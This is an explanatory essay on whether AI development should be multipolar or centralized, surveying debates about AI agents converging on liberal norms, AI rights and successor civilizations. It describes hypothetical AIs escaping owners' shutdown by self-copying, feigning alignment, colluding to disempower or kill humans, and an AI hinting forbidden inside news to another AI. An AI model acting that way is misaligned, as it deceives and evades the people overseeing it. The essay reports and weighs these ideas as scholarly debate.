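# Cooperative AI societies and the choice between multipolar and centralized AI strategy

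## What the disagreement is about

People who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about who should build the most powerful systems. Under a multipolar strategy, governments and companies keep several AI developers, and several independent AI systems, at comparable levels of power. Under a centralized strategy, they give control of the most advanced AI to one project, one state or one international authority. A related dispute is how much priority to give work that lowers the chance of AI killing everyone. Some researchers rank this work above nearly every other cause, and others think it gets too much priority.

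The disagreement is about two claims: that AI development should stay decentralized, and that preventing human extinction by AI matters less than people usually claim. Some writers support both with the same prediction. They expect many AI agents (systems that pursue goals over many steps, largely on their own) to settle on property, contract, tolerance and peaceful compromise as they deal with one another over time.

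The part about extinction reached the general public in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, posted a resignation message. Millions of people learned that leading researchers routinely discuss a 10% or 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, and sometimes a far higher one.

### The convergence claim

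In this dispute, liberal norms are respect for property, contracts and personal freedom, and lawful compromise among agents with different goals. The convergence claim is that interacting AI agents would tend to adopt these norms even if nobody builds them into each agent.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave perhaps the clearest version in a December 2025 talk, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). He argues that competition produces cooperation, because people who band together overpower people who fight alone. Some members then take the benefits and cheat, so the groups that last are those that find ways to punish cheating. Deciding each time whether cheating is worthwhile takes too much thought, so agents fall back on general rules such as "thou shalt not steal", which culture passes on. Millidge sees liberalism as another such device, which lets people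 with different beliefs ignore their differences for a while and get something done together. Because none of this depends on human biology, he thinks a society of AIs might "maybe invent the same things, like convergent evolution", the process by which unrelated species evolve similar organs.

Millidge thinks cooperation among AIs depends on several conditions. The agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They also need something to gain from trade, a memory of who cheated whom, and a way to talk. Their computing power has to be limited, since an agent that could calculate the best moment to betray each partner would have no use for general rules. He is unsure that AIs will meet all of these conditions, partly because the gaps in power between them might grow very large and they might merge instead of trading.

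Other writers make the norms depend on what humans do first. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), AIs would have reason to keep a social contract with humans once the law recognized them as actors who pay taxes and bear legal liability. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that markets under democratic government are the best way to run even a far future full of AIs and space colonies. That doesn't mean such institutions would arise unaided, and Goldstein and Salib expect that people will have to redesign some existing ones, perhaps radically. For example, elections would need redesigning if AI voters could easily reproduce themselves.

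The convergence claim matters most for unaligned AI, meaning an AI with goals that humans do not share. Such an AI need not be hostile. The stock example is a machine that wants only to have more paperclips. In a reply under his post *Consider granting AIs freedom*, the writer Matthew Barnett points out that such a machine, at roughly human ability, would do better by trading for paperclips than by stealing them and risking deactivation. So the claim can hold even for AIs that care about nobody, because it concerns how AIs treat others, whatever their goals. (Millidge thinks that AIs might also come to hold values that humans would recognize.) Goals still make some difference. In Millidge's example, an AI obsessed with paperclips and an AI obsessed with staplers have much less to trade than two humans, who want many things at many different times.

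People disagree about how strongly the human record of trade and law suggests the convergence claim. Goldstein and Salib read that record as a long run of upheavals, from the Industrial Revolution to the information age, in which markets and elections kept liberal societies from the crises that Marx and others predicted. The record suggests the claim on that reading, but much less so on two others. A commenter under Barnett's post attributes human peacefulness to a strong inborn wish to fit in, which AIs may lack. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II* traces individual rights and the rule of law to strong central governments.

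### What a singleton is

Discussions of a society of many AIs usually contrast it with a singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), defined this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody can challenge. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

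Many later writers use the word more narrowly, for one all-powerful AI. Ramez Naam does so in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, which contrasts such an AI with a "Plural" world in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* presents the alternative as existing civilization, which coordinates many separate minds and increasingly favors voluntary cooperation among them.

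Bostrom lists convergence as one way for a singleton, in his broader sense, to form, which is awkward for anyone who treats the convergence claim and the singleton as opposites. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, those values and their holders would together count as the single agency. So would a moral code and its followers if the code spread because followers gave each other preferential treatment, until joining was in everyone's interest. Bostrom adds that the code must prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behavior at the level of world society. A thin code of property and contract might not do that, because it leaves each agent to its own projects, though a thicker code might. Bostrom also notes that a singleton can contain an enormous variety of independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democratic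 state does.

A centralized strategy also differs from a singleton because it is a policy that may or may not produce one. A state could own the leading AI project and still face strong rivals abroad. Policymakers can choose options between full centralization and full decentralization. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a spectrum that runs from one superintelligent system under one global authority, through a handful of nationalized projects, to a loose network of AI agents, humans and hybrids under shared protocols and norms.

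### From the claim to the two conclusions

The convergence claim is a prediction, so an argument from it to a decentralized policy requires three more premises.

1. AI agents of comparable power that deal with one another over time tend to adopt liberal norms. (This is the convergence claim, with its main condition written in.)
2. A multipolar strategy is more likely than a centralized one to bring about such a population of agents.
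3. The agents apply the norms to humans as well, at least far enough to leave humans safe and in possession of what they own.
4. The dangers that remain when many parties have advanced AI, such as misuse and arms races, are smaller than the dangers of a single controller, such as tyranny or value lock-in (the lasting fixing of one set of values, so that nobody can correct it later).

*Conclusion: AI development should stay decentralized.*

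Much of the concern with extinction rests on reasoning like that of total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. On this view, a world of two billion happy people is twice as good as a world of one billion equally happy people, and happiness counts the same in humans, animals or machines. In the essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that a civilization spreading through space could eventually support far more than 10<sup>23</sup> human lives. At 10<sup>23</sup> lives, reducing the probability of extinction by one part in ten trillion is worth ten billion lives in expectation, which is more than the number of people now alive.

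The argument for lowering the priority keeps premise 1 and turns the same ethics around:

5. If AIs did replace humanity, they would go on to build a civilization of their own, and the norms in premise 1 would keep it peaceful and varied.
6. The AIs in it would have lives that count morally, and those lives would go about as well as the human lives they replaced.
7. The value of the long-run future depends on the sum of wellbeing in it, whoever enjoys it.

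*Conclusion: most of the loss that people attribute to human extinction would not occur if AIs were the cause, so preventing extinction by AI deserves less priority than the usual calculation gives it.*

The argument depends heavily on premise 6. Total utilitarians disagree about what wellbeing is. Some identify it with pleasant conscious experience, and on that view a civilization of AIs without consciousness would add nothing to total wellbeing, however active and law-abiding it was. Others count satisfied preferences, and on that view an AI might matter morally even if it feels nothing.

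Premise 3 also leads more directly to the conclusion about extinction. AIs that respect the lives and property of humans are less likely to kill them, so work to prevent extinction has less risk to reduce. This argument doesn't depend on utilitarianism. It lowers the estimated probability of extinction, whereas premises 5 to 7 lower the estimate of how bad extinction would be.

People can reject the argument for decentralization by disputing any of its four premises. Someone who wants a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at most mental work) might agree that AIs would trade peacefully in the long run but still think, against premise 4, that a terrorist with a powerful model would attack before then. Neither conclusion depends on the convergence claim alone. Naam's case for the plural world rests mainly on what concentrated power did in the twentieth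 century, and Barnett's most recent case for accelerating AI rests largely on how little anyone can predict about the far future.

### Developers and agents

Laws and treaties mostly affect developers. A government can fund, license, merge or break up the organizations that train AI systems. But the convergence claim is about agents, and the number of developers does not determine the number of agents.

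A single company can run millions of agents from one model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that AI agents may often interact with others very similar to themselves, such as agents running on the same chatbot. A million copies may not amount to a million independent parties, since they may share the same flaws and want the same things, which would leave them little to bargain over. A world with ten developers might therefore contain only ten AIs that matter. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Millidge calls a world with a few competing AIs an "AI-oligopoly" and distinguishes it from a "fully diluted" world of almost infinitely many. He would model the oligopoly with direct game theory, as a contest among a few known players, and the diluted world with the tools of economics and evolution.

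This matters for premise 2. A policy that preserves five rival laboratories preserves five developers, but it may not produce a large and varied population of AI agents. A central project could in principle host such a population too, if whoever ran it let the agents differ and keep what they earned.

### Replacement and an empty universe

AIs that killed all humans would presumably survive and could settle space themselves. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement" to distinguish it from a catastrophe that leaves no intelligent life, as an asteroid large enough to kill all humans might.

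The philosopher William MacAskill draws a similar distinction in a comment under Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). (Longtermists hold that effects on the very distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions.) He puts the chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars below 1%, and the chance of one that meaningfully changes the long-term value of Earth-originating civilization above 50%. Because he thinks there will very probably be a future to guide, he sees AI safety as being about who guides it.

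MacAskill's comment also distinguishes extinction from disempowerment, in which AIs take power from humans but may leave the species alive. He thinks that if humans do lose power, the species is more likely than not to survive past 2100, with a probability of perhaps 80% or more. Keeping some humans alive would take a minute share of the solar system's resources, so it would be enough for a few AIs to care slightly. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, finds the arguments that disempowerment most likely ends in extinction "quite compelling".

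### Norms among AIs and norms toward humans

Evidence that AIs trade honestly with other AIs is not yet evidence about how they would treat people. A species can have rules of fair dealing among its members and apply few of them to outsiders, as humans do when they keep contracts with one another but slaughter farm animals. Humans might also fall well short of Millidge's condition of roughly equal power.

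The commenter who doubted the human analogy under *Consider granting AIs freedom* gives the example of a pandemic. AIs do not get sick, so a community of AIs would have its own reasons to forbid theft among its members, but much weaker reasons to forbid a member from secretly releasing a pathogen that harms only humans. *Is Progress Inevitable* collects several human cases that point the other way. Native American reservations, Maori lands and very old people all keep legal protection without much power to enforce it. One explanation given there is that it is very hard for institutions to exclude a group once they have included it.

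The argument for decentralization depends on AIs following norms toward humans, at least for anyone who wants humans to fare well. The argument that a replacement civilization could be worth having (premises 5 to 7) depends only on the norms AIs follow among themselves. If AIs followed norms with one another but were indifferent to humans, premise 3 would fail and decentralization would lose much of its appeal, but the argument about a replacement civilization would be unaffected.

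## The case for many competing AI developers and agents

Barnett has defended the argument about a replacement civilization since at least early 2024 in posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good. He writes there mostly about how to treat AI agents and whether to slow AI down, and says little about how many companies should build it. The Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralized AI, argues more directly for having many developers. The economist Robin Hanson adds an argument about law.

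### Impartiality between species

In 2024 Barnett asked how much it would matter if unaligned AIs inherited the future. His answer depends on which of three moral views a person holds: total utilitarianism; what he calls human species preservationism, the view that the survival of the species matters over and above the lives of the people in it; or near-termism, the view that the people who matter most are those alive now or within the next century or so.

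| Moral view | Value of aligning AIs with human preferences | Value of delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Unclear, plausibly about zero | Unclear, plausibly about zero if the purpose is alignment |
| Human species preservationism | Clearly positive | Clearly positive if AI poses any non-negligible risk to the species |
| Near-termism | Clearly positive | Probably negative if the chance of extinction, or something as bad, is below one in three |

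Barnett finds total utilitarianism and near-termism the most convincing of the three. That is why he supports useful alignment work but not a pause.

Barnett argues that total utilitarianism gives no obvious reason to align AI with human preferences, which is surprising because many people who worry about human extinction from AI are utilitarians. He reasons that the theory gives no extra weight to human experiences or preferences. An AI will try to satisfy its preferences whether or not they match human ones, so changing what it wants doesn't obviously increase total utility.

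The argument assumes premise 7 (that the value of the future is the sum of wellbeing in it), though Barnett isn't a strict total utilitarian. He mostly defends premise 6, that the AIs' lives would count morally and go about as well as human lives. In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts, he gives two reasons. If consciousness is a physical phenomenon like any other, advanced AIs will probably have it. And developers train AIs on huge amounts of human writing, so even an AI with different preferences will probably share many human social and moral concepts. Elsewhere he suggests that consciousness isn't rare, because it seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm.

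Barnett acknowledges that the argument from human writing has a gap, because an AI could learn human concepts without caring about any of them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks people who feel warmly about AI descendants are picturing children, when corporations would be just as good a comparison. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing something like profit. Barnett replies that such an AI might still be conscious and enjoy its work, and that a human's desire for a luxury watch looks just as arbitrary from outside.

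He also thinks humans set a standard that is easy to meet, because few of them are total utilitarians. They usually create other conscious beings for some further purpose, such as food, and most would rather preserve a wilderness than build something on it that held more happiness.

Very little of this depends on AIs cooperating with humans. Barnett gives less weight to extinction mainly because he is impartial between species and because AIs are trained on human data. His claims about cooperation are a separate argument for doing so.

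The discount is fragile because the numbers are so large. One critic objected that it works only if the AI and human futures are equal in value to within one part in a billion or less. With 10<sup>23</sup> future lives at stake, a gap of one part in a billion is worth 10<sup>14</sup> lives, more than ten thousand times the present human population. Barnett answered that this calculation assumes that preventing an AI takeover would secure human control for billions of years. He thinks it more realistic that prevention would only delay the loss of control, and by a very short time in astronomical terms.

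That answer reaches the same conclusion by assuming that humans will eventually lose control whatever anyone does now, and that extra time wouldn't change what kind of AIs take over. The two futures no longer have to be equally good. In a January 2026 post, Barnett puts the burden of proof on people who favor delay, asking them to show that it would have a permanent and predictable effect on the far future.

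### The deaths of living people

Barnett thinks the risk of human extinction is small. He calls extinction "very bad", though not the loss of all value in the universe. In his view, it would be bad mostly because it would kill the eight billion people now alive, so he weighs it against other things that kill or save people.

In his January 2026 post, Barnett says he would accept a one-year delay in AI if it cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people would die in that decade of diseases and aging that AI-driven medicine might have prevented. That is up to 100 million deaths for each year of delay, or about 1.25% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive now, a delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 1.25 percentage points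 for each year it lasts. Many people who want a pause probably believe it would lower the risk by at least that much. Barnett doubts that it would lower the risk meaningfully, since he thinks technologies become safe mainly through wide use.

The one-in-three threshold for near-termists comes from a model by the economist Chad Jones. In one version, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing no matter how rich people already are (economists call this logarithmic utility), and the gains from AI can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. In other versions, wellbeing levels off toward a ceiling, so even infinite consumption adds fairly little and the model justifies much less risk. Jones found that these versions can justify more risk if AI also lengthens lives, because extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction destroys and aren't subject to the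 ceiling.

Barnett relies heavily on this exception. He tells people who call life extension speculative that extinction is speculative in the same way, because an AI too weak to cure aging is probably too weak to kill everyone. But the two tasks may not be equally hard. Barnett stresses in a later comment that medical progress depends on supporting industries. For example, hospitals could not have had MRI machines without large plants for liquefying helium. Making a deadly pathogen might require much less industry.

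### Legal freedom and the source of norms

*Consider granting AIs freedom* adds an argument about cooperation. Barnett expects capable agents, some of them unaligned, to arrive before any AI is strong enough to take over the world. At first, their owners will be able to modify them or shut them down at any moment. An agent facing this could try to escape by copying itself to other computers, or try to persuade people to give it more freedom. Without legal rights, it has a reason to pretend to be aligned, but if it can own property and sign contracts, it can admit what it wants and bargain for it.

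Barnett takes the idea from Salib and Goldstein's paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), which circulated before publication and models the conflict as a game. He would keep some controls on AIs and choose carefully which rights to grant. He thinks humans would lose little by granting rights if alignment turns out to be easy, because aligned AIs could hand their earnings to humans. He admits that legal rights would not restrain an AI that valued stealing for its own sake, but he thinks few possible agents are like that.

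This argument supports premise 3, that AIs would apply liberal norms to humans, but only if humans first write laws that make it worthwhile. It is weaker than the convergence claim because the norms are already in place when the AIs arrive. Barnett defends something closer to the convergence claim in the comments on the post, where a commenter had attributed the peacefulness of human society to an inborn wish to fit in.

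He replied that the inborn human motives are mostly basic and physical, like preferring a room at 20 degrees Celsius to one at 10. Property, contract law and financial institutions came later. People adopted them because they worked, and only then came to feel that respecting them was right. Rational AIs facing similar problems should therefore arrive at similar motives. As evidence that incentives come first, he pointed to how quickly students began cheating with ChatGPT once cheating worked. He expects schools to change the rules until honesty is in students' interest again, perhaps by having students do all their work under supervision.

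The commenter accepted that culture supplies the norms, but said that people follow them because evolution gave nearly everyone a drive to look good to those they respect. Perhaps 1% of people lack this drive, and the other 99% will punish that minority even when they lose something by doing so. In a population where nearly everyone lacked it, the police, judges and tax inspectors would be looking for chances to cheat too.

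They seem to explain different things. Barnett's account explains well how a rule against theft spreads through a society, but it is weaker on why a judge turns down a bribe that nobody would ever discover. The convergence claim has to explain both. AIs might get the drive to behave well when unobserved from human writing, or from training that rewards good behavior, but then the norms would come partly from how developers made the AIs, and less from the AIs' dealings with one another.

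Barnett has a further argument about why AIs would spare humans in particular. People protect the elderly partly because they expect to be old themselves, and today's AIs could likewise expect to be weak one day compared with newer models, so they might want a norm that protects less capable agents. He adds that a group with little power is easy to harm but gives others little reason to harm it, as hunter-gatherers do today. The commenter pointed to a motive that this leaves out: AIs could all gain by agreeing to wipe out humans and take their property. (The two also disagreed about the political scientist James Fearon's theory of why wars happen.)

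### Peaceful disempowerment

Barnett (2025) argues in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* that humans should be willing to lose their dominance if it happens peacefully rather than violently. In the peaceful case, humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making would fall, eventually to a very low level, but individual people would keep their rights and might become richer. He would not count it as peaceful if AIs stole humanity's wealth or heated the atmosphere until humans died.

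Barnett compares humans to the landowning aristocracy, an analogy he borrows from Beren Millidge. Before the Industrial Revolution, this small class owned almost everything and lived on rents, as humans might live on the work of AIs. Within one or two centuries, its role was minor at best. Millidge emphasizes how completely the aristocracy faded, while Barnett emphasizes that many individual aristocrats invested in industry and did well, because most of the new wealth was not taken from them.

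The moral argument is that nobody should deny a sophisticated mind freedom because of what it is made of. People let children grow up, acquire adult rights and become powerful without requiring them to serve their parents' interests. Barnett asks readers to imagine parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them and rewrite its mind if it develops a harmless wish of its own, such as collecting paperclips. Most people would be horrified, and he thinks a lot of AI alignment research has the same aim. He accepts practical reasons for going slowly, because humans have long experience of how children turn out and almost none with AIs.

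The comparison with children assumes that AIs have minds of the relevant kind. Guillaume Corlouer objects in the comments that an AI might have sophisticated abilities but no conscious experience, in which case its preferences might not matter in themselves. Barnett leans toward giving preferences moral weight, so this objection troubles him less. Another commenter doubts that the preferences would be the AI's own. The commenter says that if Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a model Anthropic released in 2024) had legal status, it would sign all its rights back to Anthropic if the company asked nicely.

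Barnett has since made a harsher historical comparison in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* (2026), likening humans facing AI to hunter-gatherers facing agriculture. Farming ended the world as hunter-gatherers knew it, through war, slavery and the replacement of whole populations, yet humanity went on, and he is glad it did. He predicts that humans and AIs will coexist peacefully, though he says only that he suspects the change to AI will be "less calamitous". The comparison supports his view that replacement is not the end of all value, but it is poor evidence for a peaceful transition, because many hunter-gatherers suffered what he himself defines as violent disempowerment.

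Barnett also stands to profit from his views, as he concedes, because he helped start an AI company, Mechanize. He says he formed those views before he helped start the company, and points to hundreds of skeptical comments and posts from 2023 onward.

### Whether AIs could earn more than subsistence

The aristocracy lost its position because other people earned wages and accumulated wealth. In a comment on the 2025 post, Lukas Finnveden asked how AIs would ever do the same. Humans start out owning everything. Some humans might create independent AIs and give them money, but Finnveden doubts they would spend a large fraction of the world's wealth that way. A government could pay AIs a basic income, but it would then have to restrict who may create AIs, because otherwise anyone could bankrupt it by making more.

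The remaining option is work, but Finnveden expects AI wages to fall to subsistence, meaning just enough to pay for the computers the AI runs on. Most employers would rather use an AI that does what they intend than pay extra for one with plans of its own. Even if nobody could build such obedient AIs, developers could make any number of copies with varied motivations, and those willing to work for subsistence pay would set the wage for the rest.

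Barnett replied that most freed slaves also began with almost nothing and had to live by their labor, and that there is nothing inherently wrong with AIs earning subsistence wages. He thinks they might earn more for a while, because the first AI workers would enter today's market, where abundant capital and scarce labor keep human wages well above subsistence. He gives the example of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which could charge $20 a month if it owned itself, cover its own hosting and perhaps have money left over. Later wages would depend on whether AI workers become cheaper to multiply than ordinary capital, which he finds plausible but not certain. He adds that regulation could keep AI wages up by making new AIs expensive to create.

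I think Finnveden has the stronger argument, at least for the long run. Copying software is a very cheap way to add workers, and Barnett gives no strong reason why AI labor would stay scarce without legal limits on copying. This weakens the earlier post's claim that legal rights would keep AIs peaceful by giving them a lawful way to pursue their goals, because an AI that earns only its running costs has little left to spend on those goals. Limits on copying might fix this, but someone would have to enforce them on every developer, which is in tension with a decentralized world.

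### Checks and balances

The Foresight writers ask how to extend human institutions to AIs. *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024) updates an earlier book by Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson. It starts from the premise that people want different things, that future AIs may want very alien things, and that nobody knows how to settle which goals are best, so it recommends voluntary cooperation. People tend to agree to an exchange only if they expect to benefit, so a society that runs on voluntary exchange should tend to move in steps that help somebody and harm nobody. This is only a rule of thumb, as Duettmann says, since two parties can freely agree to something that ruins a third.

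The book's chapter on AI, which offers existing civilization as the alternative to a singleton, takes the US Constitution as its model. James Madison and the other framers gave each official as little power as the job required and set institutions against one another, rather than trying to find rulers with the right values. They accepted that this would make government slower. The Foresight Institute wants to treat AIs the same way. If each agent is a small player among many with other goals, it needs the others' help to get what it wants, so it has an interest in maintaining the framework that lets it ask for that help.

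This is a version of premise 1, and it depends on every agent staying small. The chapter also makes a concession that is hard to reconcile with Barnett's account of norms. Human contracts leave much unwritten, and people fill the gaps honestly partly because they feel shame and are bad at hiding their motives. The Foresight writers expect it to be hard to build AIs with similar traits, and they call the prospect of agents with an unlimited ability to fake "frightening". They cite an experiment in which an AI, forbidden to disclose bad inside news about Microsoft, mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI understood the hint. They therefore agree, in effect, with the commenter who thought that human nature holds society together. Even so, *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a response to the original book, calls the book very optimistic about AIs being cooperative.

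*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues for premise 4, that a single controller is more dangerous than many. It warns of value lock-in and of ruthless people competing for control of a project with ultimate power. It also argues that one organization would miss more deception, because it would test its AIs less thoroughly than a whole industry and its users would. A single project would also give attackers a single target.

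Its most distinctive argument is that the race for control could provoke a nuclear attack before anyone wins. Several countries have nuclear weapons, and if one of them believed that a rival was about to gain permanent control of the world through AI, it would have a reason to attack first, even if the belief was mistaken. This counts against a strategy that Millidge describes in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, which is to reach the singleton first and give up only as much safety as winning the race requires. A first strike would endanger everyone, including people who would have been happy with the winner's values.

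The essay acknowledges the risks of a multipolar world, including the spread of AI-assisted bioweapons and cyberattacks, repeated attempts at takeover, and races that leave everyone worse off. It argues that people have explored too little whether such a world would be safer overall, but doesn't claim that it would be. For premise 2, that a multipolar strategy would produce the right population of agents, it mostly proposes technologies to build. One is a personal AI that looks for deals on its owner's behalf and makes them easier to negotiate and enforce. Another is software like seL4, an operating-system core that gives each component access only to what it needs, so that an attacker who breaks into one part can't easily reach the rest. Foresight's grant program for such work provides $3 million to $5 million a year, a tiny fraction of what the leading AI companies spend.

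A commenter on the essay pointed out that having more AIs raises the chance that at least one is well aligned, but also the chance that at least one is badly aligned. If each AI independently has an 80% chance of being well aligned, a single AI has a 20% chance of being badly aligned. With ten, the chance that at least one is badly aligned is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%, though it is almost certain that at least one is well aligned. Whether ten are safer than one then depends on whether the well-aligned AIs can contain the badly aligned ones. If all ten are trained similarly, they may fail together, which would remove much of the benefit of having ten.

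### Shared law instead of shared values

Robin Hanson made an earlier, simpler argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He describes a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, and he thought they had missed the big picture. He argues that people choosing a country to move to look for a place where their skills are in demand, goods are cheap, and the law protects them from theft and violence, rather than studying surveys of the residents' values.

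Hanson argues that while robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be as capable as possible and law-abiding, because such robots make good trading partners. Once robots are far ahead, he says, humans will be more like retirees choosing where to live. They will have little to sell, so they will mainly need the robots to respect their property. He thinks humans could prosper for a long time if the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans.

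That condition matches premise 3 almost word for word. Hanson doesn't claim that it will come about by itself, but he recommends working toward it, describing shared law as something people "should most strive to create and preserve". His argument therefore supports working on legal institutions, and it would apply even if AIs had no natural tendency to converge on liberal norms.

The retirement comparison depends on theft staying unprofitable. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, by a doubter who later changed their mind somewhat, argues that a powerful AI would seem to gain by taking a human's property whenever the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything the human might produce with it. As AI gets better at using resources, what the human could produce becomes worth almost nothing in comparison. Hanson's phrase about using the same law suggests that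 stealing could still have a large cost, because if AIs rely on property law to deal with each other, robbing humans might weaken a system the AIs need. But AIs could perhaps write an exception for humans without damaging the rest of the law.

A commenter on Hanson's post agreed with him about law but added that it must include effective ways to prevent centralized power. For most of history, the commenter argued, elites used their power to cheat in markets and courts, and fair trade became possible only when rivals could stop them. The same might happen with many competing AIs, but not under a singleton. Hanson doesn't discuss in his post how many AIs or developers there should be, so the commenter's requirement is what connects his argument to a multipolar strategy.

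## The case for central control and for reducing extinction risk first

People who reject Barnett's conclusions usually give one of two reasons, which they often conflate. The first is that AIs that replaced humanity might fill the universe with things of little worth, so extinction by AI would be about as bad as the usual calculation implies. The second is that if several developers race each other, one of them may build or leak something catastrophic, so a single project should build the most advanced AI.

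The argument about values is an objection to premise 6 (that the AIs' lives would count morally and go about as well as human lives). It doesn't settle how many developers there should be, because a single project could also build an AI with worthless goals. The argument about competition is an objection to premise 4 (that many parties with advanced AI are less dangerous than one controller). It would apply even if AIs later built a flourishing civilization, because an attack with a leaked model would still have killed people.

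### Whether AIs would want anything worthwhile

Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. In 2023 he wrote that he would count it as a win if strange artificial minds filled the future with their own kinds of fun, even kinds he could barely understand. So he agrees with Barnett that the minds need not be human, but he doesn't expect AIs to produce that future.

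His reason is that wanting other minds to flourish is itself a human value. Humans have selfish desires, such as a taste for vanilla ice cream, and broad ones, such as wanting everyone to have ice cream they like and aliens to get whatever aliens enjoy. Other minds have no reason to share the broad desires just because they feel less parochial to humans. A person can wish an ant queen well without her wishing the person well in return. Developers would therefore have to instill the broad desires in an AI, and Soares doesn't think they are on track to do it.

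Soares states this position more than he argues for it, and he leaves open where human generosity came from. One commenter suggested that humans care about others because they evolved in groups where helping benefited the helper, and that training AIs in similar surroundings might produce some of the same concern. This would extend the convergence claim from norms to values, but it depends on repeating an accident of evolution, which rewarded useful help and produced people who care even about those who could never return the help. A better optimizer might learn to help only when it benefits from doing so. If the commenter is right, how developers train their agents may matter more than how many developers there are.

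### A very small amount of kindness

In the comments, Paul Christiano accepted Soares's narrow point but disputed a related claim, that AIs would care so little about humans that they would kill everyone. He argued that humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even creatures with no power. Like MacAskill, he thought that slight concern of this kind would be enough for AIs to spare humans, since leaving humans alone might take a trillionth of the universe's resources.

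Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, thinks human kindness depended on many accidents. Early humans had to trade favors, couldn't keep explicit track of debts and kinship, and understood each other through empathy. Christiano takes him to conclude that aliens have perhaps a 5% chance of being nice and AIs almost none, but finds the list of accidents unconvincing. In Soares's paraphrase, Christiano replies that humans are the only advanced minds anyone has seen and they turned out slightly kind, so one might start with a 50% chance of kindness and lower it to 10% because of the accidents, but not to 0.1%.

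Soares doubted that an AI with a trace of kindness would express it in a way its recipients welcomed. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but would rather spend it on a version that eventually taught them the meaning of friendship. Christiano answered that ordinary helpers notice when recipients hate their help, and try something else. A more pessimistic commenter asked why an AI that was one-trillionth kind couldn't also be one-trillionth cruel.

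Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. The difference between that and near-certain death matters enormously to someone who cares mainly about people now alive, but it matters much less for premise 6. If an AI spends a trillionth of its resources on keeping humans contented, then on a total utilitarian view almost all the value of the future depends on how it uses the rest.

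*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* criticizes a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AIs built with current methods will have motives too alien to be safe. The essay is part of a series that proposes avoiding this danger by controlling both what AIs want and what they can do, well enough that developers can use their labor to make the next generation safe. An AI that is safe to use under those conditions might still be a poor choice to take control of the universe's future.

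### Which AIs would make good successors

Christiano asked in 2018 which unaligned AIs people should be happy to see inherit the future. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction has zero value, a good successor must offer at least 90% of the value of an aligned AI. He guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AIs in general might recover only 25% of the expected value that humanity loses by building them, though he said more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%.

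His comparison with an automated PepsiCo comes from the same essay. He thinks neither that comparison nor the one with children is accurate. He is more concerned that people will confuse an AI's welfare with the worth of its goals. If an AI could suffer, mistreating it would be wrong, but its goals might still not be worth achieving. Companies will also be able to build AIs that seem very sympathetic, and anyone who doubts them may then look like a moral monster.

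Yet Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would qualify, and he offers a thought experiment he calls insane. Engineers simulate a planet until evolution produces a civilization slightly less mature than ours, then hand that civilization control of the real world. If every civilization did this, each would give up its own planet and receive another, which seems better than each running a 10% risk of extinction. A selfish civilization could cheat by keeping its planet and accepting a second one, so before handing over control, the engineers would test whether the simulated people would make the same offer to others.

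The test checks for fair treatment of strangers in one's power, which is close to what premise 3 requires of AIs, and it doesn't require human goals. Even so, Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned AI to a probably good successor. People who keep control can think longer and hand it over later, but they couldn't take it back from a successor that turned out badly.

### Value as a byproduct and value on purpose

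Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) drew long objections from two AI safety researchers, Ryan Greenblatt and Rohin Shah. Greenblatt thought the post paid too much attention to the economy. An AI doing accounts might have pleasant experiences as a byproduct, but minds designed to have good lives could have far more wellbeing for the same computing power. Even two civilizations trying to create good experiences might disagree about which are best, so that one would judge the other's future to have a hundredth of the value of its own or less. On this view, the value of the future depends almost entirely on who will try to create good lives and what they will count as good.

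Greenblatt's argument doesn't require most humans to be altruists. Suppose 10% of people, weighted by wealth, want to do as much good as possible and 90% want status. The status-seekers might bid up the price of land on Earth or the best-looking stars, leaving computing power cheap for the altruists.

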